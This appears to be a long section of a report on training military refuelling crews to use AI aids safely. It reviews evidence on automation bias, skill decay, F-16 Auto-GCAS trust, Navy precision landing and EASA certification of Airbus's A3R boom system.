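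These results seem to conflict with Parasuraman and Manzey's well-known 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, in which they concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". If "prevented" means eliminated, the results are consistent with that conclusion, because some trained students still made the error. But a fall from 9 in 44 to 2 in 44 would be well worth having on a tanker. The more serious doubt is how long the benefit lasts, because the students met the test failure within hours of the training failure, whereas a boom operator might not meet one for years.

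### How often the aid should fail in training

In the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people watched an aid more closely while its reliability kept changing. This does not show that they would have stayed alert afterwards with an aid whose reliability was constant, which is what crews will have in service. Varying the aid's reliability throughout a course may therefore not keep crews alert once they are in service.

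Trainees who see frequent failures may also come to expect too many. Suppose a simulated boom system makes an error in one contact out of five, and the real one in one out of 5,000. A trainee who assumed the two were equally reliable would expect 1,000 times too many errors and might turn a useful system off. Reichenbach and colleagues found that trust fell sharply after one failure, then recovered slowly over the next ten correct diagnoses but stayed below that of people who had seen no failure. A course therefore needs plenty of approaches on which the aid is right and the pilot does better by following it.

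Varying reliability with the conditions makes more sense. If testing has shown a sensor to be poor in cloud, it should fail more often in simulated cloud and hardly ever in simulated daylight. The trainee then learns where to be careful, and the instructor can say openly that failures are more common in the simulator than in the air. No experiment described here has tested this approach, but it follows from the aim of matching trust to the situation.

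### Checks, callouts and desktop drills

In the first Berlin experiment, students who caught the wrong diagnosis had looked at 89% of the relevant readings on earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who followed it. This supports requiring an independent check before a crew acts on advice, although careful people may simply check more and make fewer mistakes. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review that found that the best design measures against automation bias make people verify the output themselves.

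However, a required check can become an empty habit. In the first experiment, a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading that proved it wrong. To investigate this, Reichenbach and colleagues stopped the simulation straight after the final decision and asked students what they had seen. Of the eleven who had followed the bad advice, six had not checked everything. The other five had, but four of them seemed to have looked at the readings without taking them in.

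For this reason, a callout should include what the person saw. A boom operator can say "checked" without looking, but has to look to say "nozzle on the socket, receiver steady". The evidence for callouts in refuelling is mostly indirect. The Asiana crash suggests that they help, but a second person can make the same mistake as the first, and Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals. A second person helps most when they have a different source of information. In a helicopter, one pilot flies by looking outside while the other monitors the aircraft, so the second pilot could compare the display with the operator's calls. A single-seat fighter pilot's only possible partner is on the tanker.

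Pilots must also make checks early enough. Taking three seconds to confirm the speed causes little delay at the pre-contact position, where the receiver has to stop anyway, but would use up most of the final approach to a drogue.

Crews can practise such checks on an ordinary computer. *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters* (Hurault, Jarry and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 40 military aircrew at the French air force academy's research centre. They wore virtual-reality headsets and flew a low-level route. Every 90 seconds, a simulated drone proposed a target with a picture and a statement of its location. Half the statements were wrong, and the crew member had up to 10 seconds to judge each one.

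After the first flight, 18 participants spent 45 minutes at a desktop computer judging 160 more proposals, with feedback after each. The other 22 had no training. Everyone flew again the next day.

| | Errors before | Errors after | Response time before | Response time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained group | 48% | 25% | 7.5 seconds | 6.0 seconds |
| Untrained group | 51% | 43% | 7.9 seconds | 7.1 seconds |

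Participants trained on a screen for less than an hour and wore the virtual reality headset only for the test, so their improvement isn't evidence for virtual reality training. It did carry over to a more realistic task. Half the statements were wrong, so guessing would give an error rate of 50%, and both groups started at about that level. The drill probably taught participants how to make the judgement. It is less clear whether it also taught them when to distrust a machine, because the error rate combines accepting wrong proposals with rejecting right ones.

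An air force could build the same kind of drill for refuelling. A trainee would watch a tanker grow in the windscreen for a few seconds, see a displayed speed, and decide whether it matches the tanker's growth. Hurault and colleagues' trained group still needed six seconds per judgement, so trainees would have to become much faster before they could rely on this skill near the drogue.

### The West Point comparison

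Kahn and colleagues asked whether future army officers follow wrong AI advice less often than civilians do. In May 2025 they tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022, were 25 or younger, and had attended university.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and participants could keep their original answer or change it. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right. They also told participants either that the adviser had been extensively tested or that testing was still under way.

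The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice.

| | West Point cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, as a share of all trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, as a share of trials with wrong advice, after statistical adjustment | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not change their answer when the AI was right, as a share of all trials with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
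| Correct answers in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Education in science, technology, engineering or mathematics | 59% | 36% |
| Women | 28% | 57% |
| Year of the test | 2025 | 2022 |

Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. Kahn and colleagues call the result in the third row "algorithm aversion" and conclude that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to accept good advice.

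That conclusion is doubtful because of how they seem to have counted trials. They say they analysed trials in which the AI contradicted the cadet's first answer. But 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, about four-ninths of them with AI advice. That makes roughly 520 trials with advice, and they report 516. The figure therefore appears to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice. The similar percentages are therefore weak evidence about whether either group distrusted the AI. Kahn and colleagues also note that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it.

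The difference in following wrong advice is better supported, but it does not show that training caused it, because the study did not assign some cadets to a course and others to none. The cadets had passed a selective admission process, were better at the practice task and knew more about AI than the civilians. Every civilian also took the test in 2022 and every cadet in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar, so no statistical adjustment can separate the effect of West Point from the effect of those years.

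Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, attitudes to AI and knowledge of it, and the gap remained. In the same analysis, however, people who knew more about AI were not significantly less likely to follow wrong advice. If lessons about AI explained the cadets' success, one would expect greater knowledge to show at least some benefit. Selection, military habits or the cadets' general caution could also explain the gap. To test whether teaching helps, the academy could give a randomly chosen half of a class a short course on wrong AI advice and test everyone afterwards.

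Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they believed the adviser was well tested (8.5% of the time, against 4.6%), while the description of the adviser made almost no difference to civilians. In the experiment, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so heeding it didn't help the cadets. In service, an aid's test record should help crews judge its advice. Briefings ought to include that record for crews who are inclined to use it, along with the conditions in which the aid hasn't been tested.

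### How F-16 pilots came to trust an automatic rescue

The experiments lasted hours or days, but trust in a working system forms over years. Researchers have followed how that trust develops in F-16 pilots who fly with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system takes control, levels the wings, pulls up hard and then returns control to the pilot. It can save a pilot who is disoriented or unconscious.

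Engineers had worked on the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System since at least 1983, and pilots resisted it fiercely, according to *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a presentation from the Australian Society of Air Safety Investigators. The US Air Force began fitting the system to F-16s in September 2014. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that it had saved two pilots within four months.

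In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) interviewed 15 test pilots about why they had come to trust the system. The most important factor was that it rarely intervened when it wasn't needed. To avoid needless interventions, the developers had pilots fly towards terrain and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable continuing. The system intervenes only after a pilot would have pulled up, but while the aircraft can still clear the ground. The test pilots also liked seeing the system work in trials, and recognised its manoeuvre as the one they would have flown.

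An air force could set a closing-speed warning in the same way. Suppose that when an approach is too fast, experienced pilots begin to slow down at about 9 m, and an aircraft at that speed can still stop closing if it starts slowing at 6 m. A warning set between those distances would rarely disturb a pilot who already had the approach under control. Instructors would then have fewer false alarms to explain, and pilots would have less reason to ignore a real warning.

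Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, followed operational F-16 pilots through the study's first year. Most pilots trusted the system appropriately. They kept a healthy scepticism, tended to blame its faults on hardware, and were reassured by the lives it had saved. They also reported that a pilot's reputation did not suffer when the system intervened. This matters for refuelling because a pilot who expects ridicule for an unnecessary breakaway may hesitate over a necessary one. Instructors and commanders can influence this by treating an early stop as good flying.

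Both studies raised the worry that pilots may fly more aggressively with an aid. Two arrows on the pilot's display move toward each other as the aircraft approaches the point where Auto-GCAS will act. The arrows help pilots anticipate the system, but pilots could also use them to fly closer to the ground than before. DLR saw A400M pilots approach a self-steering drogue more aggressively. A course can address this by comparing the speed of each trainee's approaches with and without the aid, and showing trainees if they fly faster with it.

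This evidence comes mainly from interviews with pilots. It also concerns a system that acts by itself, so pilots need only leave it switched on and fly as usual. The evidence is useful for deciding how to introduce A3R to sceptical boom operators, but less useful for judging whether they would notice A3R making a mistake.

### Can design do the work instead?

Some of the best results in this field came from changing the machine rather than the training. Pilots came to trust Auto-GCAS largely because its designers removed false alarms, and DLR solved a problem with its steerable drogue by changing when the drogue steered. A design change also protects pilots who are tired, have forgotten their training or never had it.

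*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* also argues for design, because some AI reaches its advice through calculations too complex for a pilot to follow, however much theory they learn, unless the system explains them. The paper sets out 165 requirements for designers and the organisations around them. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends small obstacles, such as an extra click at a critical decision, to slow users down before they accept an answer.

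Many design changes alter how often people follow the AI without helping them tell good advice from bad. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode about 28% of its correct advice and 39% of its wrong advice, so they followed most of the wrong advice. More detailed interfaces did not make them better at telling the two apart.

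Explanations can make people more likely to follow an AI's wrong advice. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people made a choice and then saw the AI's suggestion. When the AI disagreed and was wrong, written explanations persuaded people without AI experience to switch to the wrong answer 73% of the time. People with AI experience switched most often when shown bar charts, 59% of the time. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) also found that written reasoning increased reliance on wrong advice. Experienced tutors resisted the AI's errors better than the public. But when the AI gave only a label and it was wrong, 66% of the tutors' answers were wrong too, compared with 76% of the public's.

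None of these people were approaching a tanker. Most had no quick, independent way to check the answer they were judging, but designers of refuelling systems can often provide one. An explanation of why the software estimates the speed at 2 knots is unlikely to help a pilot four seconds from contact. A second sensor that blanks the display when the measurements disagree would help, and pilots would need little training to use it.

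Designers should therefore try first to remove any failure that they can foresee and that would leave the crew only seconds to respond. Training should cover the remaining failures, as well as those that crews must handle for years until a redesign arrives, such as the KC-46's new cameras.

### A sample course

The sequence below is for receiver pilots learning to use a closing-speed display that also gives advice. Boom operators could follow the same order, with A3R and its failures in place of the display. Nobody has tested the course as a whole.

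| Step | What the pilot does | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unaided flying | Refuels competently without the display | Mostly judgement. The Berlin students who first passed a manual test made fewer errors, but their experiment differed in other ways. |
| 2. Briefing | Learns what the display measures, where it fails and how thoroughly it has been tested | Evidence that a briefing is too weak on its own. Cadets did respond to information about testing. |
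| 3. Desktop drill | Judges whether displayed speeds match short video clips, with feedback | One experiment with aircrew, on a different task |
| 4. Working aid | Flies simulated approaches on which following the display prevents a mistake | Interviews with F-16 test pilots |
| 5. Failures | Meets a missing warning, a frozen speed and wrong advice in separate approaches | Good evidence from two experiments, both with students |
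| 6. Crew practice | Counts between distance calls and stops when the sources disagree | Judgement, with some support from accidents |
| 7. Mixed conditions | Flies longer sessions with rare, unannounced failures, most of them in poor visibility | Judgement |
| 8. Real refuelling | Uses the working display in the air with an instructor | Judgement |
| 9. Refresher | Meets an unannounced failure in the simulator some months later | Judgement. The Berlin experiments tested people within hours. |

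The fifth step has the best evidence, and it is easy to include once the simulator can reproduce the failures. In the Berlin experiments, one or two failures were enough to change people's behaviour, so a pilot may need to experience only a couple of failures of each kind. The instructor should not produce them in the air close to a tanker, because a trainee who failed to notice one could cause an accident.

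The timing of the refresher is the biggest guess. An air force could test it at little extra cost by randomly assigning pilots who finish the course to two equal groups, one facing its next unannounced AI failure after three months and the other after nine. If far fewer pilots in the nine-month group caught the failure, nine months would be too long to wait for a refresher.

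## Keeping the ability to refuel without the AI

When a pilot notices that the speed display has frozen, the crews can either make contact without it or give up and leave the receiver to find fuel elsewhere. Making contact without the display takes a skill that the pilot may not have used for months, so an air force has to decide how much practice that skill is worth.

### Which skills fade

Research suggests that pilots who stop flying lose thinking skills sooner than fine manual control, which Bainbridge expected to be among the first things an idle operator lost. In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments and tested them after four months without flying. Their control of the aircraft had held up well if they had learned it thoroughly, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising that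 something was wrong.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) recount that experiment and ask whether the same thing happens to pilots who fly constantly but leave most of the work to the automation. They tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged about 17,800 flying hours, in a full simulator at NASA. The pilots flew with the autopilot, then by hand while following the flight director, and then by hand on the basic instruments alone. They also navigated by radio beacon without the flight computer. Finally, three instruments failed after the researchers had secretly disabled the system that would normally announce the failures.

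Only two of the 16 ever practised flying without both the autopilot and the flight director, and none practised navigating without the computer.

| Task | Errors |
|---|---|
| Hold an assigned speed during arrival, on autopilot | 4 of 48 |
| The same, by hand on basic instruments | 7 of 48 |
| Set the final approach course without the computer | 4 of 16 |
| Identify the point for abandoning the approach | 7 of 16 |
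| Fly the correct heading after abandoning it | 6 of 16 |
| Hold altitude with a faulty altimeter | 12 of 16 |
| Avoid a stall warning with false airspeed readings | 15 of 16 |

The small difference between the first two rows could be due to chance. But hand-flying suffered when the pilots were busiest, climbing away from an abandoned approach. During that climb, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one hand-flown condition and 2 of 32 in the other.

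The altimeter fault produced the most useful result for refuelling. All 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but 12 still followed the faulty altimeter and strayed from their altitude. These included all five pilots who never looked at the other altimeters, which were working, and seven of the eleven who did. Pilots who had practised puzzling instrument faults at their airlines did no better on any of the three failures, possibly because airlines rehearse the same few faults.

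Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots every two minutes or so what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time on autopilot and 7% of the time when they flew by hand on basic instruments. Those whose minds wandered most made more navigation errors and triggered more stall warnings. The researchers suspect that whether pilots keep their thinking skills depends on whether they follow what the automation is doing. That is plausible, but the study found only a correlation among 16 pilots, which could equally mean that weaker pilots' minds wander more. Nobody had tested these pilots before they moved to automated aircraft, so the study is stronger evidence that their skills were poor than that their skills had declined.

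Receiver pilots may also lose their manual flying skills without practice. In *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014) had 57 Airbus pilots, chosen for their very different amounts of practice and training, fly an approach and landing on basic instruments. They found that these differences had a significant effect on how well the pilots flew.

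The two results may differ partly because of what counts as an error. Casner and colleagues recorded an error only when a pilot strayed by more than 10 knots or 300 feet (about 90 m), which is reasonable for an airliner. A receiver refuelling from a hose must stay within a band of perhaps 7 m, and a good closing speed is 2 to 4 knots. Rustiness that would go unnoticed in a 747 could make a pilot miss the drogue or hit it too hard.

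A refuelling unit therefore needs to practise both kinds of skill, but it can do so in different places. Judging closing speed from the tanker's size, remembering what to do after a failed contact and working out which reading is false are mostly mental skills, and Casner and colleagues point to evidence that a computer-based simulator can maintain such skills. Pilots need a realistic simulator or an aircraft to practise flying the last few metres behind a drogue.

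### Doctors who worked with AI and then without it

The best-known recent evidence that AI in particular can weaken a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The usual measure of quality is the share of patients in whom the doctor finds an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. AI that marks suspected growths on the screen raises that share. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied what happened when doctors who were used to the AI worked without it.

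Researchers compared 1,443 examinations done without AI at four Polish centres, from the three months before the AI was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. HMP Global Learning Network gives the 95% confidence interval for the fall as 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be slight or very large. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

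The study compared two periods, with different patients in each. Anything else that changed at about the same time, such as the doctors' workload, could have caused some or all of the fall. The researchers themselves stressed the limits of an observational study, according to Scimex. A stronger design would have included similar centres that never received the AI.

The change was also oddly fast, since experienced doctors are unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like within three months. They may instead have got used to waiting for the AI to mark something, and searched less actively when it was off. In a published reply, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite a review of automation bias, which would fit this explanation. If it is right, the doctors need to change a habit rather than relearn a skill.

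Later evidence suggests the opposite. Okumura and colleagues followed the use of a similar aid, and *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on their work, called the result a "reassuring signal". Both learning and deskilling are possible. A doctor can learn a little each time the aid marks a growth they had overlooked, but an aid that is nearly always right also gives them a reason to look less carefully. Which effect is stronger may depend on how people use the aid.

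The study is mainly relevant to the visual monitoring in refuelling. A boom operator who has supervised A3R for months might search the picture less actively for a drifting receiver, even when A3R is off. Working unaided some of the time would not necessarily prevent this, since the Polish doctors were still doing some examinations without AI. The study is much less relevant to steering, because a pilot who misses the drogue sees it at once and corrects on the next attempt, whereas a doctor who misses a growth may never find out. The 6-point fall should not be used to estimate refuelling errors.

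### What aviation authorities ask of airline pilots

Aviation authorities worried about pilots' hand-flying well before AI reached the cockpit. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sent operators a safety alert urging them to improve their pilots' manual flying, according to *An Intelligent Evaluation Algorithm for Pilot Flight Training Ability Based on Multimodal Information Fusion*. It has since issued more alerts and advisory circulars. According to *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, which presents them as a model for surgeons, these documents advise pilots to maintain their ability to control the flight path by hand, follow what the automation is doing and keep checking that its output is reasonable. Guidance from 2022 covers hand-flying, automation and monitoring together.

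Alerts and advisory circulars are advice, and an airline can follow them in different ways, but the rules on recent experience are binding and set fixed time limits. In the United States, according to Casner and colleagues, a pilot can go almost two years without flying and still fly under visual rules without passengers, but loses the right to fly on instruments after six months. Instrument flying demands more thinking, so its shorter limit is consistent with the 1971 findings.

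Pilots need to practise because continuous automation "could lead to degradation" of their ability to recover the aircraft quickly, according to the airlines' association IATA, quoted in *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems*. Air France 447 is the usual example.

An air force could borrow the FAA's approach, but it would have to define more precisely what counts as practice. Eleven of the 16 pilots in Casner's study sometimes switched off the autopilot but still followed the flight director's steering commands. Casner and colleagues think this is probably too little to keep a pilot's instrument scan sharp. Similarly, a receiver pilot who switches off DLR's speed hold but leaves the speed display on would practise using the throttle but not judging the speed.

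### How the US Navy cut landing practice

The US Navy went in the opposite direction with carrier landings, one of the hardest manual tasks in flying. In the last seconds of an approach, a pilot might make 300 tiny corrections. With precision landing mode, introduced in 2016, the pilot often needs fewer than ten, because the mode coordinates the engine and control surfaces to hold the descent path. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Implementing Precision Landing Mode* reports that successful landings rose from 92% of approaches to 98%, so failures fell by three quarters. The pilot still flies the aircraft, so the mode is closer to DLR's control aids for receivers than to A3R.

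The Navy then reduced training in steps:

- In 2017, it estimated that the mode would cut practice landings ashore by 20%, according to U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Timeline for Release of Final EIS for Growler Operations at NAS Whidbey* (2017). One plan for that base reduced them from 42,000 a year to about 29,000, a larger fall because squadrons would also have fewer pilots.
- By 2021, the mode had cut training requirements on carrier qualification deployments by up to 50%, according to NAVAIR's *Navy’s latest flight control technology sustains safety in the skies* (2021).
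- In March 2025, the Navy held the last required carrier qualification for student fighter pilots. They now land on a carrier for the first time after graduating, in the squadron that teaches them their front-line jet (TWZ's *Carrier Qualifications Axed From Graduation Requirements For New Navy Fighter Pilots*).
- In March 2026, it confirmed that its next training jet will not have to make carrier-style landings, as reported by Everstine, in *U.S. Navy Finalizes T-45 Replacement Requirements*. Students will fly the approach and break off before touchdown, then learn the rest by other means, according to TWZ.

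The Navy's stated reasons for ending the carrier landing requirement are the new technology and the need to get pilots to the fleet sooner. The change would also save money. White (2025) explains a further argument in *Navy ends carrier landings as a requirement to earn ‘Wings of Gold’*. The present training jet lacks the landing mode, so students were spending weeks on a dangerous skill that they would perform quite differently for the rest of their careers.

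The Navy first tried the change on several groups of students, who skipped the early carrier landings between 2022 and 2024. Trevor Phillips-Levine, a naval aviator, said in Sandboxx's *The Navy’s plan for its next trainer jet shows how carrier aviation has changed* that those students differed from the others in the procedures around the ship but not in the landing itself. This is one officer's account, without figures, but it fits the evidence from airline pilots, in that the mode took care of the handling and left the students to manage everything else.

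Critics think the Navy is relying too much on the mode. In the U.S. Naval Institute's *We Will Pay for Compromising on the T-45 Replacement* (2020), a naval flight officer described the first time their pilot used it at sea. The pilot had engaged it outside its limits, and everything looked and felt wrong. The pilot switched it off and landed from habit. A newer pilot might not have that habit.

Supporters reply that any electrical damage bad enough to disable the mode would also rule out a manual landing. Since an upgrade in 2020, the mode has worked after some failures, including the loss of an engine. This is a good answer to the worry about breakdowns, but nothing had broken in the flight officer's story. The mode's tolerance of failures also wouldn't have helped the pilot of an F-35C that hit the deck hard in 2022, who, according to Phillips-Levine, had not switched the mode on.

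The Navy still requires student pilots bound for the E-2 radar aircraft, which does not yet have such a mode, to qualify on a carrier. Trevithick (2026) reports in *Carrier Qualifications Still Happening For A Few Navy Fighter Pilots In Training* that 17 of the 26 students who qualified in June 2026 were future E-2 pilots, and only two were future fighter pilots, who took spare places. Fighter pilots must still land on a carrier before joining the fleet, but after nearly a decade of using the aid, the Navy now has them learn a simpler version of the skill later. No refuelling aid has a comparable public record.

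### What a refuelling unit can choose

The choice depends first on whether the receiver can reach an airfield without refuelling. Suppose a fighter reaches the tanker with 4,000 kg of fuel, burns 60 kg a minute and must land with 1,000 kg. It can fly for another 50 minutes. If the nearest airfield is 30 minutes away, the crews have 20 minutes to restart the aid or find another tanker, and the fighter can still divert safely if neither works. If it is 70 minutes away, somebody has to make the contact by hand.

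Planners can often remove the problem by scheduling the refuelling earlier, while the fighter can still reach land. Where they can't, or where turning back would abandon people who depend on the mission, the unit needs pilots who can refuel manually.

Whether that skill helps also depends on what has failed. If A3R's software crashes but the cameras still work, a practised operator can take over. But if the cameras fail on a tanker with no rear window, even a skilled operator can't see the socket. The Navy's supporters make the same point about electrical damage. A unit should go through its own list of possible failures before it pays for practice.

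| Choice | When it is defensible | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted contacts at fixed intervals | Some missions cannot be abandoned, and manual contact is possible after likely failures | Each contact carries more risk than an aided one |
| Simulator practice | Crews can usually abandon the mission, or the simulator reproduces the task well | Pilots may learn the simulator's quirks |
| A cadre of manual experts | Planners know in advance which missions need them | The expert may be on the wrong aircraft |
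| Giving up the manual skill | Every mission can be abandoned, or a separate backup can finish the contact | Very hard to reverse once the instructors have gone |

Unassisted contacts need not require extra flights, because a crew can switch the aid off for a contact it was going to make anyway, but they do add risk. Suppose an operator makes 300 contacts a year, 30 of them by hand. A practised operator damages an aircraft once in 2,000 manual contacts, the automatic system does so once in 10,000, and an operator who is out of practice does so once in 100. The 30 practice contacts then add 0.012 accidents a year. Each time the aid fails, having a practised operator take over instead of one who is out of practice avoids 0.0095 accidents.

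On these invented figures, practice in the air reduces damage overall only if each operator has to take over more than about 1.3 times a year. A reliable aid might fail less often than that, but a receiver running out of fuel over the sea is far worse than a bent boom, which would justify practising for much rarer failures. A unit can lower the risk of practice by doing it in good weather with an experienced receiver pilot, although that leaves the operator less prepared for bad weather at night.

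Nobody has measured how long pilots can go between manual refuelling practice sessions before their skills decline. In a 1971 study, four months without flying was too long for pilots to maintain their thinking skills, so a unit that depends on manual contact should start with a shorter interval and adjust it based on its own results.

Simulator practice avoids the added risk. *Surgery and technical skill decay*, a review of similar problems among surgeons, describes an experiment in which 15 novices either trained on a keyhole-surgery simulator or had no training. Five months later, the trained group did slightly worse on the simulator but kept its improvement when operating on live pigs. This result is encouraging, but the study was very small and included only beginners. Simulators also have to reproduce what can go wrong, and the KC-46 simulator did not reproduce the boom jam.

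A cadre suits boom refuelling better than drogue refuelling, because one expert boom operator can serve every receiver, whereas with a drogue each receiver's pilot needs the skill. Even with a boom, the unit has to plan which flights carry an expert. If a quarter of operators are experts and each tanker carries one operator chosen at random, three in four flights will leave without an expert.

Completely giving up the ability to refuel without the AI could make sense for a training squadron that always refuels close to its base, but it would be reckless for a unit that crosses oceans with an aid that has been in use for only a few years.

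A unit should log aided and unaided contacts separately and record which aids were on, so that its currency records show which pilots have practised without the aids.

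## Approving the AI system and setting its limits

System certification determines when crews may use an AI aid, and a unit needs to know this before it can plan practice with and without the aid. The approving authority examines the evidence and sets limits, such as use only in daylight or only with certain types of receiver. Crews use the aid within those limits, where the approval makes them responsible for catching certain faults, and refuel by hand in all other conditions.

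A course written before the approval may teach the wrong thing. Suppose engineers find that a closing-speed display reads too low in cloud. The authority could forbid its use there, and pilots would have to learn to switch it off before entering cloud. Or the authority could allow its use if the pilot compares it with the boom operator's distance calls, and pilots would have to practise that comparison instead.

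Some pilots have to train before the authority approves the system. If the safety case assumes that pilots will notice a frozen display within four seconds, the authority needs evidence that they can, and only pilots who have learned to use a prototype can provide it. Boeing had too little evidence of this kind for its assumption about how 737 MAX crews would react. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which regulates civil aviation in the EU, now suggests that authorities ask whether the human role is "realistic in normal and abnormal operations" (EASA (2026)).

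### A3R's approval, first for daylight and then for night

A3R, Airbus's automatic boom control, reached full approval in two steps. Airbus and Singapore's air force announced their collaboration in February 2020. By 2021 they had finished flight trials and expected certification that year, according to FlightGlobal. Spain's National Institute for Aerospace Technology (INTA) certified the system for daylight in July 2022. One of Singapore's tankers was used in the development, flight tests and certification, according to Airbus (2022).

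Approval for night use followed three and a half years later, in February 2026. The work behind it also covered a wider flight envelope (the range of conditions in which the aircraft may fly) and several types of receiver. FlightGlobal gives no reason for the gap, but A3R uses cameras to find the socket, so darkness is an obvious difficulty.

The last column below is an inference from the limits, since neither Airbus nor INTA has published a syllabus.

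| Limit | What the approval covers | What it implies for training |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Daylight from July 2022, night from February 2026 | Operators needed manual skill for every night contact until 2026. They now need to practise A3R's failures in the dark. |
| Receivers | Several types, which the announcement does not name | Operators need the list, and must be able to refuel any other type by hand. |
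| Flight envelope | A wider one than before, without public figures | Operators must know where the edge is and stop using A3R before they reach it. |
| Tanker | Only tankers with A3R, which existing aircraft need physical changes to carry | Operators who move between modified and unmodified tankers need to stay current on both. |

The list of approved receivers shows which aircraft can be refuelled with A3R. A photograph of a refuelling, such as the one in FlightGlobal's report of an F-15 refuelling at night with A3R, is not enough to establish approval. The list matters most when aircraft from another country arrive. The visiting pilot can fly as usual, but the operator may have to work without A3R because nobody has tested it with that aircraft.

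A daylight limit also creates an awkward handover at dusk. Suppose eight receivers need ten minutes each and the tanker starts refuelling an hour before the limit. The operator supervises A3R for the first six, then flies the boom by hand for the last two as the light fails. Approval for night use removes that handover, but it also removes the night contacts that operators had to make by hand, so a unit that wants to keep its manual night refuelling skills now has to schedule them.

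### How much testing a limit needs

"Operational design domain" is EASA's term for the conditions in which an AI system may work. In its guidance, EASA asks the applicant to define these conditions and show that they contain no gaps in safety. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), one method EASA suggests is to divide the domain into many small boxes, each representing a combination of conditions. The applicant would then check how much data falls in each box and how steadily the software behaves there.

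If engineers describe a contact by six variables (light, cloud, turbulence, height, closing speed and type of receiver) and divide each into five bands, they get 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations. The 120 automatic contacts that Airbus had made by April 2020 could have covered fewer than 1% of these. Later campaigns added more contacts, and engineers can discard impossible combinations, but simulation still has to cover most of them. Somebody then has to show that the simulation matches real flight, including glare and rain.

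Flight tests are also too few to prove on their own that dangerous errors are rare. If 120 contacts pass without one, the true rate could still be as high as one in 40, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show by flying alone that the rate is below one in 5,000, a manufacturer would need about 15,000 contacts in a row without a dangerous error. Approval therefore also has to rest on analysis and simulation, and on someone or something that can stop the system when it goes wrong.

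Crews must also be able to recognise the limits. Engineers may find that the vision software fails below a certain level of contrast, but an operator cannot measure contrast during an approach. "Do not use with the sun within 20 degrees of the receiver" is a limit an operator can follow and an instructor can test. If a limit cannot be worded this way, the system should detect the condition itself and block engagement.

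### EASA's levels of AI

EASA classifies AI systems by how much they leave to people. It uses four levels, numbered 0 to 3, and divides levels 1, 2 and 3 into two sublevels each. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* sets out the sublevels. The refuelling examples below are illustrative, because EASA has not classified these systems.

| Level | What the AI does | Refuelling example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision | Software that compiles fuel records |
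| 1A | Helps a person take in information | A display that highlights the drogue |
| 1B | Helps a person decide | The Chinese program that recommends a tanker for each receiver |
| 2A and 2B | Decides or acts by itself while a person oversees it | A3R |
| 3A | Decides and acts with little human involvement, though a person can override it | An automatic tanker with a remote supervisor |
| 3B | Decides and acts, and nobody can override it | A tanker and a drone that refuel entirely by themselves |

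The levels measure how much authority the AI has, not how dangerous its errors could be. A Level 1 display that shows a closure rate of 2 knots when the receiver is closing at 6 could cause a collision, while a Level 2 program that adjusts the cabin lights could not. EASA therefore also considers safety impact when deciding how much evidence to ask for. Crews should not confuse these levels with Beacon AI's own scale for Murdock.

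Not every aid in this report would count as AI under the scheme. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, Waller's 2025 presentation for the agency, includes machine learning, programs that reason from stored knowledge, and search and optimisation under AI. The Chinese allocation program probably qualifies. DLR's speed hold probably does not, because it is ordinary control software. A3R would qualify if its vision software learned from example images. An air force gains little from arguing over the label, since a crew has to catch a wrong speed whatever kind of software produced it.

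The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, objects to the middle of the scale. It told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers and warned against giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. It also pointed out that an AI system operating beyond its limits may produce a made-up answer with no warning to the user.

The second point is a good reason to make a system signal when it leaves its domain. The first is harder to accept for refuelling, because automatic separation is safer once the boom is too close for the operator to react. The association's rule suits slower decisions, such as whether to begin the contact.

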